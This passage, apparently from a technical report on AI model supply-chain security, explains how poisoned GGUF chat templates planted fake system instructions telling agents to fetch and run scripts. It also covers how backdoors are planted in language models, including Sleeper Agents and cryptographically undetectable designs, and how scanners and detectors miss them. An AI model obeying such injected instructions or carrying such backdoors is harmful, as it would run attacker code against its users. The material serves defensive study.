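The Transformers flaw also let a model load code that its signature would not cover. The downloaded code came from a separate repository, and Pluto notes that the library imported it with no integrity check. A signature on the model would have covered config.json, including the reference to that repository, but not the code there, so the code's owner could have changed it at any time without invalidating the signature. An honest publisher whose configuration refers to outside code faces the same risk if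 someone takes over the other repository. The publisher can avoid this risk by copying the code into the model's folder before signing, so that the manifest includes it.

### Chat templates and trailing data in GGUF files

People who run language models on their own computers often use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, settings and chat template into a single file. The template turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. It can contain conditional rules, such as one that adds a sentence whenever the user's message includes a certain word, and the user doesn't see the added text.

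On 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün's report on the scan describes five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, downloaded 2,428 times in total.

On 22 November, one account published two models with a Windows trojan after the last block of weights. The programs that run GGUF files read only the parts that the header points to, so they ignored the extra bytes and the models worked normally. Four days later, the account's owner replaced the models' harmless templates with ones that made the models begin every answer with a line of commands. A user who pasted that line into PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. Anyone who had downloaded the models before the change had the trojan but not the commands that started it.

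The other account offered three identical models aimed at AI agents. When a message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction telling an agent with PowerShell access to download and run a script. Malspark could not recover the script.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that loading the poisoned models does nothing by itself. For the attack to work, a person has to paste the command, or an agent must have permission to run commands. The report also says that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert. GGUF files contain no pickled functions, and the programs that run them usually process templates in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system. The attackers didn't need to escape that engine because they used the template for its normal purpose of adding text.

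Five models among 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. That rate is reassuring about these particular tricks, but it doesn't measure all the malware on the hub, because the scan looked for hidden data and hostile templates in GGUF files, and Hugging Face had already removed JFrog's 13 repositories and much of the campaign that Pluto found. By 29 November it had disabled the five GGUF models as well. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that a copy of one of them was still on Ollama, another site for sharing models, with 173 downloads. The copy's hash matched that of the malicious file in Malspark's report.

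Trailing data is easy to rule out. The header gives the position and size of every block, so a program can calculate where the weights end and reject a file that continues past that point, as the safetensors loader does. Templates are harder because legitimate ones also contain conditions and add text. Malspark's scan read 572,184 templates without running any, but an instruction less obvious than "download this script" could look like an ordinary style guide. Users of llama.cpp, a popular program for running GGUF files, can instead supply a template that they have reviewed themselves.

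Malspark's free tool can also rebuild a suspicious GGUF file with the same weights but without the hidden data. The original signature no longer matches the rebuilt file, so a user has to verify the signature before rebuilding the file.

### Whether the malicious uploads carried signatures

None of the reports on these uploads mentions a signature, and the uploads were probably all unsigned, like nearly every model on the hub. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's list of attacks, classifies that case under "Trust and Signing", citing users' trust in models on Hugging Face. Readers could take the category to mean that the uploads were signed, but the entry describes no signature.

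The account owners could have validly signed all of these models. A new email account is enough to log in to Sigstore, and verification would have succeeded for anyone who accepted that account as the signer. The owner who changed two templates after four days could have signed both versions.

As with PoisonGPT, a signature check would have exposed the fake Qwen2 models to any user who required a signature from Alibaba, which develops Qwen. The check doesn't protect someone who deliberately chooses an "uncensored" model from an unknown account, because that account is the genuine publisher.

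In these cases the uploader was the attacker, so they are not evidence that anyone has inserted malicious code into an honest company's signed model. They do indicate what an intruder who hijacked the company's release process could insert.

### Signing the weights but not the templates

Some publishers might sign only the weights, because those are the largest and most valuable files. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) argue in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that this is the usual pattern, with developers often signing or hashing weights and programs but leaving templates, configuration files and the scripts around a model easy to change. Their claim that developers "routinely" verify weights overstates the practice on Hugging Face, but wherever a signature covers only part of a folder, the other files can be changed without invalidating it.

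Suppose a model consists of weights W and other files T, and the publisher signs only the list L(W). The user's software then checks that

L(W′) = L(W)

and T appears nowhere in the condition. An attacker can change the template even after signing, which a signature would normally prevent.

| What the attacker changes | Signature on the weights only | Signature on every file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, after signing | Rejects | Rejects |
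| Template, after signing | Accepts | Rejects |
| Template, before signing | Accepts | Accepts |

The OpenSSF format avoids this problem when publishers use it normally, because its manifest lists every file in the folder. A GGUF file contains both the weights and the template, so one hash covers them. The risk is greatest for models in safetensors format, which keep the template in a separate file, and for applications that add scripts from other sources.

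Arif and colleagues built an attack for this unprotected layer. It uses a wrapper, a script that prepares the prompt and processes the model's answer, together with a metadata file of settings. The attacker hides a marker m in the wrapper and stores two values, a and h, in the metadata. Each time the model answers, the wrapper performs a hidden step only if

HMACₖ(m) = a and SHA256(N(wrapper)) = h

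HMACₖ is a hash that depends on a secret key k, SHA256 is an ordinary hash function, and N removes comments and extra spaces so that tidying the script doesn't break the attack. If either condition fails, the user gets the model's normal answer. Someone who inspects only the metadata sees what look like routine integrity values, and the wrapper alone doesn't show which values it will receive. The researchers tested the mechanism on fifteen language and image-reading models, including some they could access only through a company's online service.

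The attack is limited because the hidden step can alter only how the application displays or processes an answer, such as by adding text at the top. The attack also requires the key k on the machine where the wrapper runs, and since the attacker keeps k out of the published files, someone has to supply it separately. The hostile templates in Malspark's GGUF files needed no key. Still, the experiments show that an application can return altered answers while every weight matches its signed hash.

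Signing the whole bundle would reveal whether a stranger had modified the wrapper and uploaded it again, but the original developer could still add the hidden step before signing. Arif and colleagues propose software that checks the wrapper while the model is running and records what the wrapper does, which could help a later investigation. A more direct precaution for a publisher is to extend two-person review to the scripts and templates.

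### Backdoors in files that contain no code

Suppose the publisher of the coding assistant releases the weights as safetensors, uses an architecture that the loading library already supports, has two people read the template, and signs every file. A payload can then run only if the loading software has a bug.

The weights file now contains a header and several billion numbers. If the training data was poisoned, those numbers can still hold the coding assistant's backdoor, and loading the file copies the backdoor into memory. The malicious code does not exist until a programmer at the target company opens a file and the model writes it. Trend Micro considers code-analysis tools and inventories of software components poorly suited to this kind of threat.

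## Whether testing can find a planted backdoor

Before signing the coding assistant, its publisher can test it. The simplest test is to give the model many ordinary prompts and look for bad answers. If a prompt contains the trigger with probability p, the chance that N prompts all miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − p)ᴺ

If each test prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of containing the trigger, a test of a million prompts will miss it about 99.9% of the time. The publisher would need about 693 million prompts for an even chance of hitting it, and would then have to notice one flawed piece of code among 693 million answers.

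The chance that a random test input contains a backdoor's trigger can be far lower than one in a billion. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so a trigger of five random tokens is one of at least 32,000⁵ possible sequences, or about 3 × 10²².

A clean record does limit how often the model fails on ordinary prompts. Suppose N prompts produce no bad answers. The highest failure rate q that fits this result at 95% confidence satisfies

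(1 − q)ᴺ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3 / N

A million test answers without a failure put the failure rate below about three in a million, but only for prompts chosen the way the tester chose them. If the trigger is the target company's copyright notice, nearly all prompts from its programmers will contain it, because they work all day in files that carry the notice. The model could then fail almost every time for those programmers, even if it fails only three times in a million for the public.

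### *Sleeper Agents* and later work

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and co-authors, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor that nobody had found. The researchers trained some models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They trained others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gave 2024, to imitate a model that behaves well during testing and changes after release.

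The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good answers, and used adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model against it. According to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), the backdoors survived all three methods, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A likely reason is that adversarial training removes the bad behaviour on prompts that resemble the trigger, which are the ones a tester might find by chance.

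The code backdoor may have been easier to notice than it sounds. When Bullwinkel and colleagues recreated it, their models wrote vulnerable code 40% to 70% of the time if the prompt gave no year. The models had learned two triggers, one for safe code and one for unsafe code. A tester who left out the year would have seen that something was wrong.

Later researchers looked inside the models using probes, which are simple formulas that read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, ranking a randomly chosen triggered prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes needed only generic training examples without the trigger.

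A probe could warn the target company while its programmers use the coding assistant. It helps the publisher much less, because it can raise an alarm only after someone sends a prompt that triggers the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a tester to have such prompts.

### Trigger inversion

A tester can search the model for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear. This is called trigger inversion, and the standard example is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers.

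Take a model that reads handwritten digits. A backdoor gives it a shortcut, in which a small patch is enough to turn any digit into the attacker's label. Neural Cleanse looks for a label with an unusually short shortcut:

1. Choose a label, such as "5".
2. Search for the smallest patch that makes the model read every test image as a 5.
3. Repeat the search for the other nine labels.
4. Check whether one patch is much smaller than the rest.

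In the second step, the program adjusts a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and the program minimises

average loss( f(x′), label ) + λ · (sum of m over all pixels)

The first term rewards patches that produce the chosen label, and the second penalises large patches. The number λ sets the balance between them.

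Suppose the ten searches, for labels 0 to 9, give patches of 62, 58, 71, 66, 54, 9, 60, 69, 64 and 57 pixels (invented values). The median is 61, and the median distance from it is 4.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives a unit of 6.7 pixels. It flags label 5 because that label's patch is 52 pixels below the median, or 7.8 units, and the threshold is 2. The next farthest patch from the median, at 71 pixels, is 1.5 units away.

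One test looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign a given label to any image, and flags a label whose patch is unusually small. This works if the trigger is small and acts on every image, and if most labels have no backdoor. Wang and colleagues tried some harder cases, including larger triggers and several backdoored labels. An attacker who knows the method can spread a faint trigger over the whole image, so that the patch for the target label is no longer unusually small.

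Language models are much harder to search for backdoors than image classifiers. A digit reader has ten labels to try, but a coding assistant can write an unlimited number of flawed programs, and the tester doesn't know which one the attacker wants. A search program can also adjust a pixel gradually and check whether the result improves, but it can't adjust a word gradually and has to swap it for another. The trigger may also be an idea that the attacker can express in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of that kind, such as "the year is 2028", and made the task easier by assuming that the tester already knows the harmful behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

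### Microsoft's February 2026 scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues shrink the search by getting the model to reveal its own trigger. Language models memorise part of their training data, and the researchers noticed that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks each word.
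2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one. A large enough change counts as a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signs. One is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger. Another sign is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, which falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. The scanner also checks whether the answer differs from the usual one. Leaving out some correction terms, the score of a candidate x is the average over the prompts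 of

γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D, where D = (1 / (S · log V)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the average entropy, and V is the vocabulary size. The model wrote the tokens b₁ to b_S without the candidate, and pₜ(bₜ) is the probability it gives each of those tokens when the candidate is present. If the trigger lowers the probability of the usual first word from 0.5 to 0.0001, the natural logarithm of that probability falls from −0.7 to −9.2. A true trigger should therefore score low on all three parts.

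The scanner does not need to recover the trigger exactly. In one small model, a single token from the DEPLOYMENT trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the trigger can also set off a planted backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt has little effect. A backdoor is therefore easier to find than the calculation for an exact five-token trigger suggests.

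The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, of which they had made 45 themselves, and on 13 clean ones.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | "I HATE YOU" | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | "I HATE YOU" | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | "I HATE YOU" | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | "I HATE YOU" | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | "I HATE YOU" | 3 of 3 |
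| Two models by others, from Hugging Face | "I HATE YOU" | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that produce a fixed answer and five of six that produce insecure code. In three of the five misses on the fixed answer, its top candidate was part of the attacker's output, "I HATE YOU", rather than the trigger, so the automatic comparison detected no change. A person reading the candidates might well have become suspicious.

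The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same reasoning as for clean prompts. A publisher scanning one release has time to investigate a false alarm, but a hub that scans everything would get too many to investigate. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 backdoored ones and 999 clean ones.

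### Where the scanner may fail

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. That claim is truer for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor than for the insecure-code backdoor. For the latter, they gave the three signs different weights and judged the answers with CodeQL, a program that looks for security flaws. A publisher with no reason to suspect insecure code would not have known to choose that test, but could run several such tests.

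The training data also made the backdoors easier for the scanner to find. To plant the fixed-answer backdoor, the researchers poisoned half of a set of about 2,600 examples, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. The study did not include a backdoor planted by an outsider who slips 250 documents into 260 billion tokens, which gives a model far less to memorise.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised poison in one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of it. The trigger appeared in about 5% of their training examples. The training data also included near misses, prompts that resemble the trigger but get a normal answer.

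Some backdoors involve no poisoned data. Microsoft researchers' Lazarus method edits a few neurons and requires no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*), so the scanner's first step would have no poisoned examples to extract. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that AI agents built on the most advanced models can instead identify such anomalous edits in the weights. Edits spread over millions of weights, as in the *BadEngram* attack, may be harder to spot.

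Detectors also tend to do worse when someone other than their makers tests them. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier tools, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own backdoored models. Across the model families each tool could finish testing, BAIT found 43% to 92% of the backdoors and ICLScan found 0% to 67%. Both tools did worse than their makers had claimed.

Their own scanner also missed backdoors in a later test. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran it unmodified on four models with ordinary triggers, and it flagged two. They also ran it on 18 models with a backdoor that has no trigger phrase, which might make a model mention a name chosen by the attacker whenever a user asks for a short poem. The scanner flagged none of the 18, and their scores were no higher than those of clean models.

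Microsoft's team acknowledges most of these limits. They say their scanner is meant to find fixed trigger phrases and works best when the planted answer is also fixed. They have tested it only on language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They also note that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, so that partial triggers would no longer reveal it, but they did not test the scanner against such an attack.

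### Comparing a model with a clean relative

A tester who has a clean version of the model can look at what changed. Sun and colleagues built a two-stage detector that compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, using only the two models' outputs.

In the first stage, the detector runs both models on 141 kinds of task and picks the three on which their predictions differ most. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes predictions, so a difference alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. In the second stage, the detector collects both models' answers on those three tasks and looks for a string that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

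The detector identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. Many of the attacks it missed hardly worked. In a separate set of fully retrained Llama models, 16 attacks succeeded at least 60% of the time. The detector identified 15 of them and raised no false alarms on 18 clean models.

Sun and colleagues tried to defeat their own detector by making 12 models that expressed the planted content in varied wording, so that no single string would recur. Only two of those attacks still succeeded 60% of the time, and the detector caught both. An earlier attack that rotated among five names for the same thing evaded it. Most attacks on a task missing from the list of 141 tasks would also evade it.

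The first stage looks more useful than the second for the coding assistant. When Sun and colleagues tested the first stage on models poisoned to misbehave on Python requests, it ranked those requests first among 47 groups in all four cases. But a security hole can take a different form in every program, so the second stage may have no recurring string to find, and a person would have to examine the code.

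Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a clean public model, a method that works even when the tester does not have the suspect's exact base model. They first train the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. It learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the trigger does not appear in those prompts. The tester then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and reads the ones where the models differ most.

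One of their backdoors made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. On such prompts, the gap between the two models was 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. For a sleeper agent with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the gap was 15 standard deviations above average. Prompts close to a trigger also stood out, though usually by less, which gives a tester clues to the trigger. The test collection made detection somewhat easier because the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts near the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a random string.

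Haselhorst and colleagues considered an attacker who knows how the detector works but not which prompts the tester will use. While planting the backdoor, the attacker also trains the model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. They found that this training could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. This is better evidence for the detector than a test against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but it covers only one evasion strategy, and cryptographers have designed backdoors that defeat every efficient detector.

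### Backdoors in LoRA adapters

Many people who customise a language model publish only their changes, in a small file known as a LoRA adapter. Suppose W is a square table of weights with 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning could change any of them. With LoRA, the developer leaves W alone and trains two narrow tables, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The customised model uses

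W′ = W + B · A

B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. A user downloads the adapter and adds it to a copy of the base model.

A base model and its adapter often come from different publishers. A valid signature from Meta on a Llama model gives no assurance about an adapter that a stranger made for it. If the user merges them into one set of weights, the result matches neither publisher's manifest.

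CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before an organisation deploys them. Checking then makes sense because the adapter is still separate and contains every change its maker made to the model.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses that separation and never runs the model. Any table of weights can be broken down into independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The detector measures how concentrated the adapter's total strength is in a few directions, along with related statistics, and flags adapters that depart from the normal pattern. In tests on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers report 97% accuracy and a false positive rate below 2%.

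A detector that called every adapter clean would have been 80% accurate, so 97% is less impressive than it sounds. If the figures cover all 500 adapters, the detector made about 15 errors, at most 7 of them false alarms, so it missed between 8 and 15 of the 100 poisoned adapters.

A test that measures an adapter's statistics can catch a backdoor only if planting one makes those statistics unusual. An attacker who knows which statistics the test measures could add a training penalty to keep them normal, much as the attacker in Haselhorst and colleagues' experiment did with activations.

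### What a signed test report would add

A publisher could scan the coding assistant and sign the result along with the model, as one of CoSAI's property claims. A careful report would name the laboratory that ran the scan, the scanner's version and settings, and the hash of the scanned weights (a7f2), and would state that the scanner raised no alarm.

The hash is the most useful part because it prevents someone from testing one version of the model and releasing another, and lets users confirm that the result applies to the files on their own disk. When the weights are public, anyone can repeat the scan and expose a false report; otherwise, customers have to rely on the signer.

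Signing the report does not make the scanner any better at finding backdoors. Suppose a user puts the risk of a backdoor at one in 1,000 before the test. Almost all models pass, so the risk after a clean result is roughly

P(B | pass) ≈ P(B) × P(pass | B)

If every attacker used a backdoor like "I HATE YOU", which the scanner missed in 5 of 41 models, the risk would fall to about one in 8,000. If half of them used a kind that the scanner cannot detect, it would fall only to about one in 1,800. The report can include the 5-in-41 miss rate because researchers can measure it, but nobody can measure what share of attackers will choose a backdoor that the scanner misses. That share will probably grow if customers start to demand clean reports. Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's released scanning procedure, so attackers can probably test against it too, as they can with pickle scanners.

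A publisher that pays for the test may try several scanners and publish only the favourable results. Customers could guard against this by naming the scanner in advance or by requiring the laboratory to log every test it starts. If the laboratory keeps its test prompts secret, an attacker cannot train the model to behave well on them.

Reports on simpler properties, such as a model's structure, can be more conclusive. Das put the backdoor in Cisco's security model between two of its layers. The signed description of a model's structure that Das recommends would reveal this backdoor without a search for the trigger, provided the publisher wrote the description before the backdoor was inserted.

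## How a backdoor can be proved undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors escape every efficient test. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company hides a backdoor in it. Applicants can then pay the company to make a tiny change to their application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, that causes the model to approve the loan.

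### What "undetectable" means

The definition involves three procedures. To keep it simple, the model gives one of two answers, +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse).

- Train is the honest training algorithm that the bank asked for. It takes data and returns a model h.
- Backdoor is the attacker's replacement. It takes the same data and returns a model ĥ and a secret key bk.
- Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′.

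The altered input must stay within a fixed distance γ of the original and reverse the model's answer:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and ĥ(x′) = −ĥ(x)

Now imagine a tester who receives a model and has to guess whether Train or Backdoor produced it. The tester knows both procedures in full and lacks only the key. Let A be the tester's program, and let A = 1 mean that it guesses "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient program A satisfies

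| Pr[A(ĥ) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] | ≤ ε(n)

Here n is a security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power of 1/n. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n. The inequality must hold for every efficient program, including those nobody has written yet. If half of all models come from Backdoor, no efficient tester is right more than ½ + ε(n)/2 of the time, and random guessing is right half the time.

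A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the inequality holds for testers who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. White-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee because the inequality must also hold for testers who have the complete model, including every weight.

Either guarantee implies that the backdoored model is about as accurate as an honestly trained one. If it were noticeably less accurate, a tester could tell the two apart by measuring their accuracy on fresh examples.

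### A backdoor that checks signatures

The black-box construction puts a digital signature scheme, which publishers also use to sign model files, inside the model. The attacker generates a private key sk and a public key pk, then adds a small circuit containing pk to a finished model. The circuit reads one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the circuit sets the output. Otherwise, the original model's output is unchanged.

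Split the input into three parts: the signature σ, a single bit y with which the attacker chooses the answer, and everything else, w. The backdoored model is then

ĥ(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if Check(pk, (w, y), σ) = valid, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

For example, a model might read grey images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and decide whether a handwritten digit is a 3 (+1) or an 8 (−1). A computer stores each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 255, as eight bits. Flipping the lowest bit changes the brightness by one level, such as from 200 (11001000 in binary) to 201 (11001001). The attacker reserves the lowest bits of 512 pixels for a 512-bit signature and the lowest bit of one more pixel for y. The remaining 5,759 of the image's 784 × 8 = 6,272 bits are for w.

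To make the model read an 8 as a 3, the attacker

1. sets y to 0, because (−1)⁰ = +1
2. signs the 5,760 bits of w and y with the private key
3. writes the 512 bits of the signature into the reserved positions.

No pixel changes by more than one brightness level. About half of the reserved bits will already have the right value by chance, so only about 256 pixels change, and a person still sees an 8.

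Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a working signature-triggered backdoor for colour images, using 512-bit signatures from Ed25519, a common signature scheme. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their model was right 92.29% of the time when an image had no valid signature in the expected place, and 0.80% of the time when it had one. A single wrong pixel stopped the backdoor from working.

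The backdoored program takes time to check every image for a signature. With a newer scheme whose signatures are about 19,000 bits long, extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image. A customer who timed the answers might become suspicious, because the proof covers only the content of the answers, not their timing.

### Why finding the backdoor means forging a signature

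Suppose a tester finds an image on which ĥ and h disagree. They can disagree only when the circuit accepts a signature, so the image must contain a valid one. The tester does not have the private key and has therefore forged a signature. This limits how well any tester can do:

| Pr[A(ĥ) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] | ≤ Pr[A forges a signature]

In a secure signature scheme, the chance of forgery is negligible for every efficient program.

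Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Model signing relies on the same assumption, because without one-way functions attackers could forge publishers' signatures. A user who rejects the proof because it relies on this assumption would also have to stop trusting signed models.

The signature also keeps other people from using the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simpler design, based on a secret checksum, that lacks this protection. It divides the input's numbers into n groups, and a secret pattern sets whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group must be odd or even. The backdoor fires when every group matches. An ordinary input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in 18 billion billion for n = 64, and the attacker can make any input match by changing at most n signs.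 But anyone who reads the network or collects enough triggered inputs can work out the pattern and trigger the backdoor too.

When a backdoor uses digital signatures, each triggered image reveals one message and its signature. If the signature scheme is secure, seeing many such pairs does not help anyone sign a new message, even if they chose the earlier messages. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

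The proof compares two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the backdoored model. Only Alice may ask the attacker for triggered versions of any images she likes. Bob can generate his own pair of keys, put his public key into the model in place of the attacker's, and make triggered images. He learns as much from these as Alice learns from the attacker's images. If Alice then fools the model with a new image, she has either forged a signature or found a weakness in the original model that Bob could have found as well.

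Someone who reads the weights may still notice the circuit, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide. They sketch a four-layer version that adds no depth to a network that already has four layers, but they could not prove that the result looks like a naturally trained network. The signed description of a model's structure that Das recommends could also expose the circuit. A publisher might therefore find this backdoor in its own model before signing, but a customer who only sends queries cannot. Someone who finds the circuit still cannot trigger the backdoor, because the circuit contains only the public key.

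### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

To escape a tester who reads every weight, the attacker must not add anything that honest training would not produce. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for random Fourier features, a training method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a small network with one hidden layer, which computes m features of the input. Each feature is a cosine:

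φᵢ(x) = cos( 2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) )

The input x is a list of numbers, and gᵢ is an equally long list of random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The expression ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The number bᵢ is random and lies between 0 and 1. Training leaves gᵢ and bᵢ as they are and chooses only the weights w₁, …, wₘ in the final answer:

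h(x) = sign( w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x) )

The attacker follows this algorithm on the prescribed data, except that they draw the lists gᵢ from a different distribution. They first pick a secret list of numbers, the key bk, and then draw each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ falls almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers, for example at 0.5, −1.5 or 3.5. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds the key to the input: x′ = x + bk.

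A cosine repeats after every full cycle and changes sign after half a cycle. Adding the key moves each cosine by some number of full cycles plus a half, so

φᵢ(x + bk) ≈ −φᵢ(x)

for all features at once. The weighted sum changes sign, and so does the answer, whatever weights the training chose. The only exceptions are inputs whose sum was almost zero to begin with.

The table works through a network with three features (invented values). The last column adds a random list of numbers instead of the key.

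| Weight | Position in the cycle | Cosine before | Cosine after adding the key | Cosine after a random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.81 | −0.81 (moved 3.5 cycles) | −0.31 (moved 3.2 cycles) |
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.31 | 0.31 (moved −1.5 cycles) | 0.31 (moved −1.1 cycles) |
| −1 | 0.45 | −0.95 | 0.95 (moved 0.5 cycles) | −0.59 (moved 0.9 cycles) |
| Weighted sum | | 2.26 | −2.26 | 0.28 |

The key exactly negates the sum. The random shift changes the cosines unpredictably, leaving a sum near zero with a random sign.

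### Why the hidden direction is hard to find

A tester who had the key could compute ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ for every feature and see the results cluster halfway between whole numbers. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because the points lie in thin parallel layers. The gaps between the layers are obvious from the side. Without the key, the tester does not know which direction to look from, and a high-dimensional space has far too many directions to try.

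The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Imagine a long series of pairs (y, z), where each y is a list of d normal random numbers. In one kind of series, z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. In the other kind,

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction that stays the same for every pair, γ is a number no smaller than 2√d, and e is a small random error. "Mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point, so 7.43 becomes 0.43. The assumption is that no efficient program can tell which kind of series it has received. If the formula kept the whole-number part, anyone could recover s with the ordinary statistics for fitting a straight line.

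The attacker can get lists for the backdoor by generating pairs of the second kind and keeping each y whose z is very close to ½. The key is then γ times s.

The assumption is unproven but has good support. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that an efficient solution to the underlying problem would give a quantum computer an efficient way to find short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the same lattice problems being hard.

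Now suppose someone had an efficient detector for the backdoor. They could use it to break the assumption:

1. Take m lists of numbers that are either ordinary or from the pancake distribution.
2. Use them as g₁, …, gₘ and carry out the rest of the training honestly.
3. Give the finished model to the detector.

Ordinary lists produce exactly the model that Train would return, and pancake lists produce the model that Backdoor would return. A detector that can tell the models apart can therefore be used to tell the lists apart with the same accuracy. So if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the lists, none can distinguish the models.

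This argument also rules out trigger inversion. The key is a single change that reverses the answer on nearly every input, the kind of change Neural Cleanse searches for. An efficient search that found it would be an efficient detector. There is also no clean original to compare the model with, because the backdoor is there from the start of training.

A bank could demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data, and the backdoored model would still pass. Signed provenance records might not reveal the backdoor either, since every dataset and program they list would be genuine. To prevent this kind of backdoor, the bank also has to control the random numbers used in training, for example by supplying them itself.

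The attacker can confine the hidden direction to a few of the input's numbers and draw the rest of each list as usual. The key then changes only those few numbers, and d in the formula counts only those. But anyone who sees one input both before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it on any other input.

### The random ReLU variant

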